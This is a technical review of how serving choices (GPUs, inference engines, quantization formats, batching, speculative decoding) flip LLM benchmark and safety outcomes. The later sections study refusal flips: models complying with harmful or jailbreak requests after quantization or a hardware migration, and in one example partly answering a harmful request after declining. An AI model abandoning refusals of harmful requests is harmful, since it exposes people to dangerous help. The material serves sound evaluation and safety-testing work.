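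| Model | AIME accuracy (points) | MATH500 accuracy (points) | LiveCodeBench Easy accuracy (points) | MATH500 answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 1.67 | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 2.31 | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 124 |

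Across all three levels of LiveCodeBench, the spread was 1.2 to 2.3 points for the reasoning models and 0.4 to 1.4 for the ordinary ones. On AIME, the length of a reasoning model's answer to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens. A researcher comparing methods for shortening chains of thought could easily mistake the effect of a different GPU for an improvement. Part of the contrast in length between the two kinds of model comes from their output limits, which were 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the ordinary ones.

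More precise arithmetic removed most of the variation. In FP32, each model's accuracy on AIME was the same in all twelve configurations, and the standard deviation on MATH500 never exceeded 0.23 points. Variation in FP16 was usually between that in FP32 and BF16, although one reasoning model's AIME accuracy varied more in FP16 (6.00 points) than in BF16 (4.60). The text differed across the twelve configurations for 78% to 100% of MATH500 problems in BF16, but for only 2% to 9% in FP32. This is strong evidence that rounding caused the variation, because variation caused by software settings would have persisted in FP32. Yuan and colleagues used the result to design LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but computes in 32.

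Those spreads are all between configurations that use the same number format. Changing the format is a separate intervention, and Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that switching between BF16 and FP16 changes greedy outputs even on identical hardware.

The contrast between reasoning and ordinary models is less clear than it looks in the AIME column. With random sampling, Qwen2.5 solved about 11% of the AIME problems and Llama 3.1 about 4%, so few of their answers could change from right to wrong. MATH500 gives a fairer comparison because Qwen2.5 solves about three quarters of it, and there the Qwen-based reasoning model varied only slightly more (1.04 points against 0.83). On the hardest level of LiveCodeBench, the same reasoning model solved only about 6% of the problems, which keeps its spread small even if its answers are unstable.

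### Why a standard deviation of accuracy is not a flip rate

Yuan and colleagues summarise their main result as up to 9% variation in accuracy. That figure is a standard deviation on a 30-question test, where 9 percentage points is fewer than three questions, and it cannot be compared with Rane's flip rates.

Their results for the Qwen-based reasoning model on A100 GPUs show the difference. In six BF16 configurations, the model solved 14, 14, 11, 13, 16 and 14 of the 30 AIME problems, a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Between the runs with 11 and 16 right answers, at least five problems (17% of the test) must have changed between right and wrong, and as many as 27 could have.

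The number of questions also matters. Suppose question *i* comes out right with probability *pᵢ* in a randomly chosen configuration, and that questions vary independently of one another. With *n* questions,

variance of accuracy = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n²

expected flip rate between two runs, F = 2 Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n

and therefore

standard deviation of accuracy = √(F / 2n).

A flip rate of 10% would give a standard deviation of 4.1 points on the 30 AIME problems and 1.0 point on the 500 MATH500 problems, so the larger benchmark would look about four times as stable even though answers flip equally often on both.

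Running the formula backwards suggests that the flip rates behind the MATH500 figures are roughly 7% and 9% for the two ordinary models, and 11% and 25% for the two reasoning models. The first two are not far above the 6% that Rane measured by reordering requests. These estimates are loose because a standard deviation from twelve values is imprecise, squaring it magnifies the error, and any configuration that is genuinely better than the others would inflate the result.

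Averaging over several sampled answers reduces the spread, because gains and losses cancel. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers per AIME problem at a temperature of 0.7, the standard deviation of average accuracy for the Qwen-based reasoning model was 1.7 points in BF16 across six configurations. With 64 answers it fell to 0.4 points, which happened to be lower than the 0.7 points for FP32. The number format then no longer had a visible effect on the score, although it would still affect individual answers.

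They also looked for the most disruptive hardware change. Small batches and A100 GPUs tended to make individual token probabilities vary more, but accuracy showed no clear trend. This would be expected if chance largely determines whether a small numerical difference crosses a logit margin.

### 8-bit and 4-bit formats against several kinds of noise

Generated text amplifies small differences, so it helps to look at a task that requires no generated text. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested two Cloudflare "decision models", which choose among fixed options in a single pass and write nothing. They collected 2,400 decisions from each configuration, 200 from each of twelve public tasks such as identifying a customer's intent, checking whether one statement follows from another, and answering MMLU questions. All runs used one type of NVIDIA machine. The table counts decisions in which the top option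 changed, including changes from one wrong answer to another.

| What changed | 9-billion model | 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, 8-bit (FP8) | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, at 16 bits | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
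| 16-bit to 8-bit, llama.cpp (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit, vLLM (FP8) | 51 | 39 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit, llama.cpp (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit, vLLM (NVFP4) | 139 | 136 |

No source of noise changed more than 0.92% of the decisions. The 4-bit formats clearly exceeded this, changing 3.5% to 5.8%. The 8-bit formats changed 0.9% to 2.1%, and the effect of the milder one, Q8_0, was statistically indistinguishable from that of the noisiest restart. These figures resemble Rane's for MMLU, where rounding-order changes flipped at most 0.41% and 8-bit formats about 2.6%. The measures differ slightly, but both sets of results suggest that tasks with little or no written reasoning are fairly steady until the precision drops.

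Before analysing the quantization results, Blagojevich and Sunderland predicted that FP8 would be no worse than a restart and that changing the engine would matter at least as much as 8-bit quantization. Both predictions were wrong. The second result fits with the work of Pape and colleagues, who traced large gaps between engines to software defaults. Here the prompt was fixed and the model generated no text, so a repetition penalty or an extra token could not interfere, and the engine's remaining effect was small.

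The restart floor varied, and nobody has explained why. It rose with compression on the smaller model but not on the larger one. When the researchers started the larger model's 4-bit server a third time, it differed from the first run on 22 decisions and from the second on only 4. Comparing only the second and third runs would have underestimated the floor by a factor of five. The first run had compiled its software from scratch and processed longer files, and either could explain the gap. llama.cpp handled one request at a time, which may explain its perfect record, though the researchers did not verify this.

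Combining changes again flipped fewer decisions than the sum of their separate effects would suggest. On the smaller model, switching to FP8 within vLLM flipped 51 decisions, while switching to FP8 and also changing the engine flipped 47. On the larger model, the counts were 39 and 33. As in Rane's experiment, the effect of changing two things at once can't be divided neatly into separate contributions.

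At 4 bits, gains and losses no longer always cancel out. Over the full set of 31,275 questions, NVFP4 turned 769 of the smaller model's right answers wrong and 472 of its wrong answers right, lowering its accuracy by 0.95 points. The larger model lost 0.65 points. Q4_K_M, also nominally a 4-bit format, barely changed the larger model's accuracy, so the number of bits alone is a poor predictor of accuracy loss. NVFP4 as used here also stored the activations in 4 bits.

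### Software errors that look like rounding

Differences in output should not be attributed to rounding when a bug caused them. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (Zhang, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports programming errors in published systems that combine speculative decoding with batching.

The combination is awkward because the model may accept four guessed tokens for one request and only one for another. If the software stores the batch as a rectangular block, it has to pad the shorter sequences, move their cached keys and values after every check, and keep each token's position number correct. A mistake in any of these steps gives the model the wrong text or puts the text in the wrong order.

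They compared each system's greedy output with that of the same model running one request at a time without speculation. Two systems, BSP and DSD, matched on between 0% and 3.5% of prompts and often produced repeated words or meaningless symbols. Their reported speeds were real, but much of the output was unusable. Some of the errors appeared even with a single request. DSD took one token per round from the small guessing model instead of the full model, and BSP left rejected guesses in the cache.

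Versions that kept positions and cache entries aligned matched on 90.8% to 97.3% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues consider the remaining mismatches consistent with rounding, and a control experiment with Qwen3-4B in vLLM supports this explanation. On an H100 GPU with batch-invariant kernels, all 80 test prompts matched, with or without speculation. With ordinary kernels, 66 matched under plain batching and 62 under batching with speculation, so most of the mismatches did not depend on speculation. But on an older A100, only 56 to 62 prompts matched even with the batch-invariant option on, which supports Rane's warning about other GPUs.

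Where two outputs first differ helps to tell the two causes apart. Rounding usually leaves a long stretch of identical text, because at most positions the top token leads the runner-up by more than rounding can change. DSD's output matched for at most 8% of its tokens before it diverged, which points to an error present from the start. BSP's matched for up to 40% before cache errors built up. Chodavarapu and Xu attributed divergence at or near the first token to FP16 rounding, but it looks more like DSD's pattern than like rounding.

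The evidence on widely used engines is less settled. Zhang and colleagues tested speculative decoding in SGLang and found that a deterministic mode raised exact matches on Vicuna-7B from 69.8% to 85.0%. They concluded that floating-point arithmetic caused most of the differences. But on Qwen3-8B the same mode raised matches only from 47.7% to 50.6%. Either the mode did not control all the arithmetic, or something other than rounding caused much of the mismatch.

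Speculative decoding can change most texts in one serving stack and none in another, even when both implement it correctly. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports that checking four guessed tokens per pass changed the output for 90 of 150 prompts on Qwen3-0.6B, while repeating the reference run changed none of 60. Batching without speculation changed 104 of 150. When every pass processed the same number of tokens, speculative and plain decoding agreed on all 100 prompts tested. In Zhang and colleagues' control, by contrast, speculation on single requests changed none of the 80 texts on the H100, even with ordinary kernels.

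### Small models, few engines and short answer keys

None of these experiments used a model with more than 27 billion parameters, and the graded mathematics and programming results come from models with 4 to 9 billion. It isn't clear whether larger models would have higher or lower rates. Rane notes that larger models have wider margins on easy questions but write longer answers to hard ones. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, changes to the engine, batch size and kernel altered about twice as many decisions in the larger model as in the smaller one, but two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

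vLLM produced all the graded mathematics and programming results from Rane and from Yuan and colleagues. Rane also submitted every request for a benchmark at once. On a live server, requests arrive at irregular times and vary in length, which Rane expects to raise the scheduling floor.

The benchmarks also have unusually simple answer keys. A mathematics problem has one final result, a multiple-choice question has one correct letter, and a program either passes its tests or fails. This grading ignores the rest of the text, so a derivation that reaches 26 by a different route counts as unchanged. When Rane reordered the requests, 29% of the texts changed, but the grade changed for fewer than 2%. A refusal or a conversational reply has no such key, so a judge has to assess the whole text.

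## Comparisons of whole serving stacks across five workloads

Operators who upgrade a server often change the GPU, the engine and the number format together. *DriftBench* (Vitale, 2026) measured how often graded outcomes change across such combinations on mathematics, code, safety prompts, long documents and chat.

The tests cover five models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen2.5 7B), four GPU types (NVIDIA's H100, H200 and B200, and AMD's MI300X), three engines (vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM) and three number formats (FP16, FP8 and FP4). Vitale ran 105 of the 180 possible combinations, all with greedy decoding. The 236,985 stored prompt-response pairs come to exactly 2,257 per configuration, so every configuration apparently received the same prompts.

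Vitale argues that ordinary monitoring misses this kind of change because it tracks speed or the statistics of incoming data. In one test, 3% of the graded outcomes flipped when a server moved from FP16 to FP8 on an H100. The monitoring tool Evidently registered a 2% shift in embeddings (numerical summaries of text) and flagged no failures. The 3% flip rate is close to the 3.4% that Rane measured for 8-bit weights.

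### Flip rates by workload

Mathematics had the highest flip rate, 16.74%, followed by safety at 7.97%, long-context tasks at 1.55% and code at 0.09%. Vitale's conference slides list no rate for chat.

These are averages over many different changes, so they don't show what caused any particular flip. In one of Vitale's examples, the two configurations differ in both GPU and number format. The averages also depend on which configurations were in the set. A set with more FP4 runs would probably have produced higher rates.

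These rates also include an unknown amount of background noise. Vitale fixed the random seed at 42, but that doesn't prevent changes caused by batching, and the slides report no reruns of an unchanged configuration. When Rane reordered requests, about 1.5% of the grades flipped on GSM8K and 6% on MATH500. Noise of either size would leave most of the 16.74% rate for mathematics unexplained. The long-context rate is only 1.55%, so noise could account for much of it.

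The slides define a flip as a change in correctness but do not report the graders, base accuracies or output limits for the workloads. The released data include 516 human annotations of safety and 100 of semantic similarity. Without base accuracies, readers cannot tell how close each workload came to its maximum possible flip rate, so the ranking may partly reflect how hard the prompts were for these models.

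Vitale emphasises that safety prompts flipped 88 times as often as code. This ratio is fragile because the code flip rate is close to zero. If one HumanEval problem flipped per comparison (0.61%), the ratio would fall to 13.

### What remains at temperature 0.7

Most chat services sample with some randomness, so Vitale also tested a temperature of 0.7. The residual flip rate was 5.6% for mathematics and 2.7% for safety. The slides report a 77% reduction, but both rates are about a third of those under greedy decoding, a reduction of about 66%. The 77% must refer to another average or subset.

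It's surprising that the rates fell, because sampling should raise a raw flip rate. If two runs sample independently, some grades will differ even when the serving stack stays the same. Vitale may have subtracted the variation due to sampling, combined several samples per prompt, or used the same random draws in both runs. If 5.6% is what remains after subtraction, users would see considerably more than 5.6% of answers change between runs.

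So the result supports Vitale's conclusion that infrastructure effects aren't limited to greedy decoding, but the size of the reduction is hard to interpret.

### The Portability Risk Index

Testing every combination takes a lot of resources, so Vitale proposes predicting some of the results instead. Rane calls the Portability Risk Index a regression predictor, a statistical model fitted to past measurements. It uses the workload, model, engine, hardware and number format to estimate the expected drift.

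Vitale scored the predictions with R², defined as

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is a measured value, ŷᵢ is its prediction and ȳ is the average of the measured values. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average every time. To test whether the index works on unfamiliar configurations, Vitale held out one GPU, format, engine or model at a time.

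| Held out | Others in the dataset | R² |
|---|---|---|
| B200 GPU | H100, H200, MI300X | 0.909 |
| FP4 format | FP16, FP8 | 0.763 |
| SGLang engine | vLLM, TensorRT-LLM | 0.479 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | four other models | 0.118 |

Vitale's *DriftBench* concludes in its abstract that hardware and precision cause systematic drift, which an operator can predict once before deploying, while every new engine or model needs fresh measurements. The slides recommend measuring three configurations and predicting the other twelve, which saves 80% of the testing.

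The B200 result shows that the index can predict drift on a GPU absent from its training data, but one held-out GPU can't show that hardware drift is predictable in general. The B200 has the same manufacturer as two of the three remaining GPUs, and the AMD chip might have been a harder test. SGLang's lower score likewise applies to only one engine, and Qwen2.5 may have been an unusually difficult model to leave out. In the fitted index, a marker for Qwen2.5 carried 15.4% of the predictive importance, against 3.5% for Llama 70B. With Qwen2.5 held out, the index was fitted without any data on what set that model apart.

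The index also gives a simpler explanation for the good hardware score. The safety workload contributed 33.4% of the predictive importance, TensorRT-LLM 25.1%, mathematics 11.5% and all the hardware together only 0.3%. If the GPU barely affects drift, predicting drift on a new GPU is easy once the workload, engine and model are known. Vitale makes this point too, but also attributes the systematic pattern to physical constraints such as memory bandwidth and number formats, an explanation for which the held-out test provides no evidence.

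Because flip rates differ so much between workloads, a predictor can also have a high R² and still make errors that matter in practice. Suppose it missed each of the four average rates, 16.74%, 7.97%, 1.55% and 0.09%, by 2 percentage points. The squared errors would total 16 and the squared distances from the average about 173, giving an R² of 0.91. Yet a 2-point error is larger than the long-context rate itself and twice the 1% limit that Vitale suggests for safety.

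Prediction for a new engine has an R² of 0.48, which means it removes almost half the squared error of guessing the average. Vitale describes this as barely better than guessing, which is too pessimistic. That description fits prediction for an unseen model much better, where the R² is 0.118.

Another version of the abstract, listed under MLSys' *Research-Track Oral Presentation*, also gives an R² of 0.987 on held-out test data. That is presumably for configurations whose model, engine, GPU and format had all appeared in training, which is a much easier task. The upgrade that the index was used to block affected 1 in 5 queries in one version and nearly 1 in 4 safety prompts in the other.

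### Five engines against a reference

Pape and colleagues changed only the engine, which makes their results easier to interpret. They ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, and compared each engine with Hugging Face's transformers library. Every run used one H100, FP16 and greedy decoding, with a batch size of one so that other requests could not affect the result. The four benchmarks were GSM8K, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest scores in percentage points.

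| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

The DeepSeek model's scores in transformers and Ollama differ by 16.60 points. Its final answers differed on 361 of the 1,319 questions (27.37%). Pape and colleagues count any different answer as a disagreement, including a change from one wrong answer to another, so the flip rate for this pair is between 16.60% and 27.37%.

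The 16.60 is a difference in accuracy for the most extreme of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Vitale's similar figure for mathematics, 16.74%, is an average flip rate over many changes, so the two are hardly comparable.

Most of the large GSM8K gaps come from the software defaults described earlier. For Llama 3.1 in Ollama, removing the extra start-of-text token recovered 8.34 points and turning off the repetition penalty recovered 1.67. Together, these gains almost exactly equal the gap with transformers. For the DeepSeek model, the gains from the same two corrections add up to 19.02 points, more than the gap, so their effects must overlap. LMDeploy also inserted an extra token for the DeepSeek model, which lowered its score by 4.70 points. With LMDeploy corrected and Ollama left out, the remaining five scores range from 78.24% to 78.47%, a difference of three questions.

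The differences in the text also seem to come more from changed settings than from rounding. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model's answers in Ollama were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter than the reference. Pape and colleagues note that greedy decoding can trap this model in repetition, so the penalty may have cut some of these loops short. Llama's text in Ollama diverged as early as the 12th token.

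### What the remaining numerical differences do

Once the prompts and defaults match, the effects are smaller and have no consistent direction. On GPQA, disabling prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 in llama.cpp. Making LMDeploy break exact ties as PyTorch does lowered the same model's score by 3.54 points, and disabling CUDA graphs changed scores by up to 1.52 points. Pape and colleagues compared the engines' calculations layer by layer and found that small differences accumulated until the top token changed, with no single layer responsible.

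A shift of 3.54 points on GPQA is seven of the 198 questions. The earlier formula for the spread of accuracy gives the difference between two runs a standard deviation of √(F/n), or 3.2 points if 20% of the answers flip. The larger GPQA shifts are therefore about what chance would produce when a model writes long, unstable answers, so they don't show that one way of breaking ties is better.

Repeating each run with twelve seeds does little to reduce this uncertainty. Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so most engines got the same score every time, and their twelve runs contain little more information than one. vLLM was an exception. Its GPQA score for Qwen3 Thinking 30B had a standard deviation of 2.56 points between runs, not far below the 3.45 points separating the engines.

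Pape and colleagues also repeated the GSM8K test for two models on L40 GPUs. The largest gap between engines was 17.21 points. Each engine's score on the L40 was within one point of its score on the H100. This fits Vitale's finding that hardware has little predictive importance, although accuracy can stay level while many individual answers flip.

They found that the gaps between engines hardly changed at a temperature of 0.7 either. In Ollama, the DeepSeek model scored 61.70% at that temperature and 61.87% with greedy decoding. But a repetition penalty and an extra prompt token affect the output at any temperature, so this result is weak evidence about whether rounding still matters under sampling. The same caution applies to their safety test, in which the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 points between engines.

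Hidden defaults may affect Vitale's results as well. Both studies tested vLLM and SGLang, and Pape and colleagues found that the two engines' GSM8K scores differed by less than 0.4 points for every model. They left out TensorRT-LLM, which had by far the largest engine effect in Vitale's index, because its software requirements conflicted with those of the other engines. Vitale attributes differences between engines to implementation choices such as attention kernels and memory management. The slides describe no check that all three engines received identical prompt tokens and applied the same penalties, so some of the 16.74% for mathematics could come from differences in settings.

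### How often researchers name the engine

Readers can account for these effects only if researchers say which engine they used. Pape and colleagues identified 200 inference engines and services as of January 2026, including 121 that users can run themselves. They also collected more than 35,000 papers from the 2023 to 2025 editions of five leading machine learning and language conferences, and used a language model to find 9,018 that ran open-weight models.

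Three quarters of those papers linked to code or a project page, and only 36% of the rest named the engine. Of the 6,098 GitHub repositories, 460 had disappeared or contained no source code. Among the other 5,638 repositories, 3,860 listed their software dependencies, though such lists may omit version numbers. In manual checks of 50 papers per stage, the researchers agreed with 88% of the model's classifications for relevance, 96% for code links and 94% for engines.

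Failing to name the engine matters most when two models have similar scores. Pape and colleagues found that models ranked in the same order as they did in transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was GPQA in LMDeploy, where Qwen3 4B fell from 2.5 points ahead of the DeepSeek model to half a point behind. No engine was consistently best. Transformers had the best average rank, but its lead over the other engines was not statistically reliable.

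### Why is the code rate so low?

Vitale's flip rate of 0.09% for code is hard to reconcile with other measurements. The code workload was apparently HumanEval, since the slides include a warning about teams that run only that benchmark. At 0.09%, seven comparisons of its 164 problems would produce about one flip in total. On the same benchmark, Rane saw 0.41% to 1.42% of problems flip when only the order of requests changed, and 2.64% to 4.88% with 8-bit formats.

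Pape and colleagues' results on LiveCodeBench also suggest a higher rate. The DeepSeek model solved 20.57% of the problems in transformers and 25.14% in vLLM, so at least 4.57% of the problems must have flipped between the two, about fifty times Vitale's rate. Neither stack had the default settings that distorted Ollama's scores. Some difference from Vitale's rate is expected, because LiveCodeBench's problems are harder than HumanEval's and the model wrote long chains of reasoning.

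Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If Vitale compared each model's configurations with one reference, there would be 100 comparisons and 16,400 pairs of graded programs. At 0.09%, that would mean about 15 flips, compared with 67 at Rane's lowest rate for reordered requests.

The mix of configurations doesn't explain it either. Every configuration apparently ran every workload, so code went through the same changes as mathematics. Those changes included FP4 and new engines, which should push the rate above Rane's. Even if only one comparison in ten moved to a lower precision, and each flipped 2.64% of the problems, those comparisons alone would bring the average to 0.26%.

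The starting format could account for part of the gap. Rane began with BF16 and Vitale with FP16, whose steps are eight times finer, so changes in rounding order should change fewer tokens in Vitale's tests. The finer steps would not reduce the error from converting the model to FP8 or FP4.

Code flips less often than mathematics, probably in part because a short function has fewer places for the text to diverge. Answer length can't explain the disagreement with Rane, who used the same benchmark. Blagojevich and Sunderland's models wrote no text, but moving from 16 bits to lower precision still changed 0.9% to 5.8% of their decisions.

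That leaves the grader, the accuracy and the output limit. A grader that only checked whether the output was valid code would pass almost everything, and accuracy near 100% would push the flip rate towards zero. A tight output limit could also push it towards zero, by cutting off programs before they were complete and so bringing accuracy close to 0%. In Chodavarapu and Xu's mathematics test, a 128-token limit kept accuracy below 7%. Five models ranging from Mistral 7B to Llama 70B are unlikely to all score near 0% or 100% on HumanEval if they can finish their programs and the grader runs them, so accuracy that extreme would point to a problem with the grader or the output limit.

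All three explanations remain unconfirmed, and Vitale's advice that code can tolerate FP8 depends on which is correct. Vitale released about 400 MB of raw outputs, so other researchers could run the stored programs against HumanEval's tests, calculate each model's accuracy and count the programs that stop partway through. The release also includes a script that checks 31 of the claims in about a minute, but if the script relies on the stored grades, it would reproduce any grading error.

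## Paired tests on safety prompts

A safety flip occurs when a model refuses a prompt in one run and answers it in another. A grader decides whether each reply is a refusal or an answer. The simplest grader is a rule that searches for phrases such as "I can't help". Another is a classifier, a second model that reads the request and the reply and labels the reply safe or unsafe. People can also grade replies, but this is slow, so researchers usually have them check only a sample.

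### The blocked migration

Vitale tested a planned upgrade of Llama 3.1 8B from an H100 GPU with FP16 to a B200 with FP8, using the SGLang engine throughout. Throughput rose by 31%, and latency and perplexity stayed stable.

On 520 safety prompts, however, 124 outcomes flipped (23.85%). Of these, 65 went from safe to unsafe and 59 from unsafe to safe, a net change of six prompts, or 1.15 points. An operator who compared only the two safety scores would have seen just this net change, because the other 118 flips cancelled out. The net change isn't good evidence that the new server was less safe overall. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √124, or about 11. But 65 prompts that the old server had handled safely now got unsafe replies, and Vitale reports blocking the upgrade.

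A model can stop refusing some harmful requests even when its perplexity barely changes. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) found that a 4-bit KV cache made Mistral-7B comply with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

The GPU and the number format changed together, so the 124 flips can't be attributed to either one alone. Hardware had almost no importance in Vitale's predictive index, which points to the format. But Vitale's separate test of FP8 on an H100 flipped only 3% of outcomes. If that test used the same model and prompts, which the slides don't specify, the new GPU would have to account for most of the flips. Running FP8 on the H100 and FP16 on the B200 would separate the two effects, and repeating the original configuration would show how many outcomes flip when nothing changes.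 The slides report none of these runs for the migration. The migration's flip rate is three times Vitale's average for safety prompts, so it is an extreme case.

### Changing only the batch

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, combines four studies of a smaller intervention. The main comparisons change how requests share a batch while keeping the model, prompt and greedy decoding fixed. The safety prompts were harmful requests from the public test set AdvBench, jailbreak prompts (written to get around a model's refusals) and questions about social bias. Multiple-choice and truthfulness questions served as controls to show whether batching affects responses to safety prompts more than other responses.

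The first study covered three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and batch sizes from 1 to 32. An automatic grader found flips on 0.51% of the safety comparisons and 0.14% of the controls. Kadadekar then read 63 candidate flips and judged 17 to be real changes in behaviour and the other 46 to be grading errors, such as misread rewordings of a refusal. This lowered the estimated flip rate to about 0.16%, or roughly one in 600 comparisons.

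The corrected rate is close to the controls' uncorrected rate, so much of the apparent difference between safety and other tasks may have come from the grader. The corrected rate depends on one reviewer's judgement. The review also covered only candidates the grader had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not find flips the grader had missed.

The second study extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records, and the extra fragility of safety prompts disappeared. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as control labels. Flip rates for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%, so batching alone could push the most fragile one past the 1% limit that Vitale suggests for safety prompts. The type of safety training did not predict a model's flip rate. The best predictor was how often the model's text changed, with a correlation of 0.909. Some correlation is expected, because a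 consistent grader can change a label only if the text changes. Kadadekar graded this study by matching text patterns and reports no manual correction like the one in the first study, so the rates may be too high.

In the third study, Kadadekar tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch matters by varying those requests while keeping the batch size at eight. The study found no overall effect, but it could easily have missed a small one. The test could reliably detect only a change of 4.7 points or more, about 30 times the corrected flip rate from the first study, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

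The flips show no consistent direction across these experiments.

| Comparison | Towards unsafe | Towards safe |
|---|---|---|
| Vitale, new GPU and number format | 65 | 59 |
| Kadadekar, three small models, before manual review | 26 | 18 |
| Kadadekar, 15 models | 81 | 159 |
| Kadadekar, different requests in the batch | 28 | 3 |

The flips in the last row go mostly in one direction, but there are only 31 of them. In the much larger 15-model study, flips towards refusal were twice as common as flips towards compliance. Many of Kadadekar's comparisons reuse the same prompts under several conditions, so the counts are weaker evidence than counts from the same number of unrelated prompts. These results don't support a general rule that batching makes models safer or less safe.

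### The kernel test

Kadadekar's fourth study tested the cause directly. It reran 55 candidate flips from the first study on an H100 under their original batch conditions, once with vLLM's standard kernels and once with its batch-invariant kernels. In the standard-kernel run, 22 labels flipped and 25 texts changed, while no label or text changed in the batch-invariant run.

This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused these flips, and it agrees with Rane's result on mathematics, multiple choice and code. The evidence covers only three small models in one version of vLLM on one type of GPU.

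Kadadekar chose these 55 prompts because their labels had already changed once, so the 40% rate (22 of 55) measures how often a suspected flip happens again, not how often safety answers flip in general. The corrected rate of 0.16% is the relevant estimate for the first study's prompts as a whole.

All 22 flips were on safety prompts, but only 15 went in the same direction as before. The other seven went towards safe in one study and towards unsafe in the other. For prompts like these, the outcome seems to depend on small details of the serving stack, so testing one stack would not show which answer another will give.

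### Jailbreak prompts in different engines

Pape and colleagues ran JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks, on two models in five engines and the reference library. They measured the attack success rate, the share of prompts that get a harmful answer. The rate varied by 8.9 points between engines for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B was consistently robust.

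At least 8.9% of the DeepSeek model's outcomes must therefore have differed between the two engines whose success rates were furthest apart. The true figure could be far higher, because the attack succeeded 51.8% of the time in vLLM and almost every outcome could have flipped in another engine. Llama's success rate in vLLM was only 2.0%. If it was also 2% in another engine, at most 4% of the outcomes could differ between the two. Llama's low success rate may therefore explain much of its stability.

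An 8.9-point range also doesn't show that any engine is safer. If the test used JailbreakBench's standard set of 100 harmful requests, 8.9 points is about nine requests. If a quarter of the outcomes flipped between any two of the six implementations, chance would typically produce a range of that size, by the earlier formula for the spread of accuracy. The software defaults in Ollama and LMDeploy that distorted this model's mathematics scores could also affect its refusals, so rounding may not be the cause.

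### Early tokens and borderline prompts

Xu and colleagues and Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, both cite a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Once a model begins to refuse, it usually continues. If so, rounding has only a few opportunities to turn a refusal into an answer, compared with thousands of opportunities to change a long mathematical solution, which would help explain why batching flips so few safety labels.

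It would also explain why an early change can matter so much. In Kadadekar's kernel test, 22 of the 25 changed texts also changed label, compared with about one in 17 in Rane's experiments. The contrast is exaggerated because Kadadekar selected prompts whose labels had flipped before.

An early token can change only if the model is close to undecided. Blagojevich and Sunderland found this pattern in their decision models, though not on safety prompts. In the smaller model, the top option had a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions, and these questions accounted for 98% of the flips caused by FP8 weights.

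Kaya's results suggest that safety prompts behave similarly. Kaya compared three 16-bit models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, with compressed versions of the same models in a stress test that put many replies near the boundary between refusing and complying. Compressing the models to 8 bits changed 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the labels but moved the overall rate of harmful replies by no more than 1.2 percentage points. Rerunning two of the unchanged models reproduced all 100 test replies exactly, so background noise does not explain the changes.

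Four-bit weights sometimes changed the overall compliance rate as well. On 400 jailbreak prompts, without the stress test, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. At 4 bits, it stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13, a flip rate of 16.8%. The 4-bit model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, produced no such shift, which again shows that the number of bits is a poor predictor of the effect.

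### Partial refusals and grading error

Early tokens do not explain the example Vitale published from the migration. Both replies begin by declining, one with "can't" and the other with "cannot". The H100's reply then offers help with a harmless alternative, but the B200's gives five steps towards what the user asked for. A rule that searches for refusal phrases would label both replies safe. A classifier applied to the whole reply should label the B200's unsafe, unless an output limit cuts that reply off after the first sentence.

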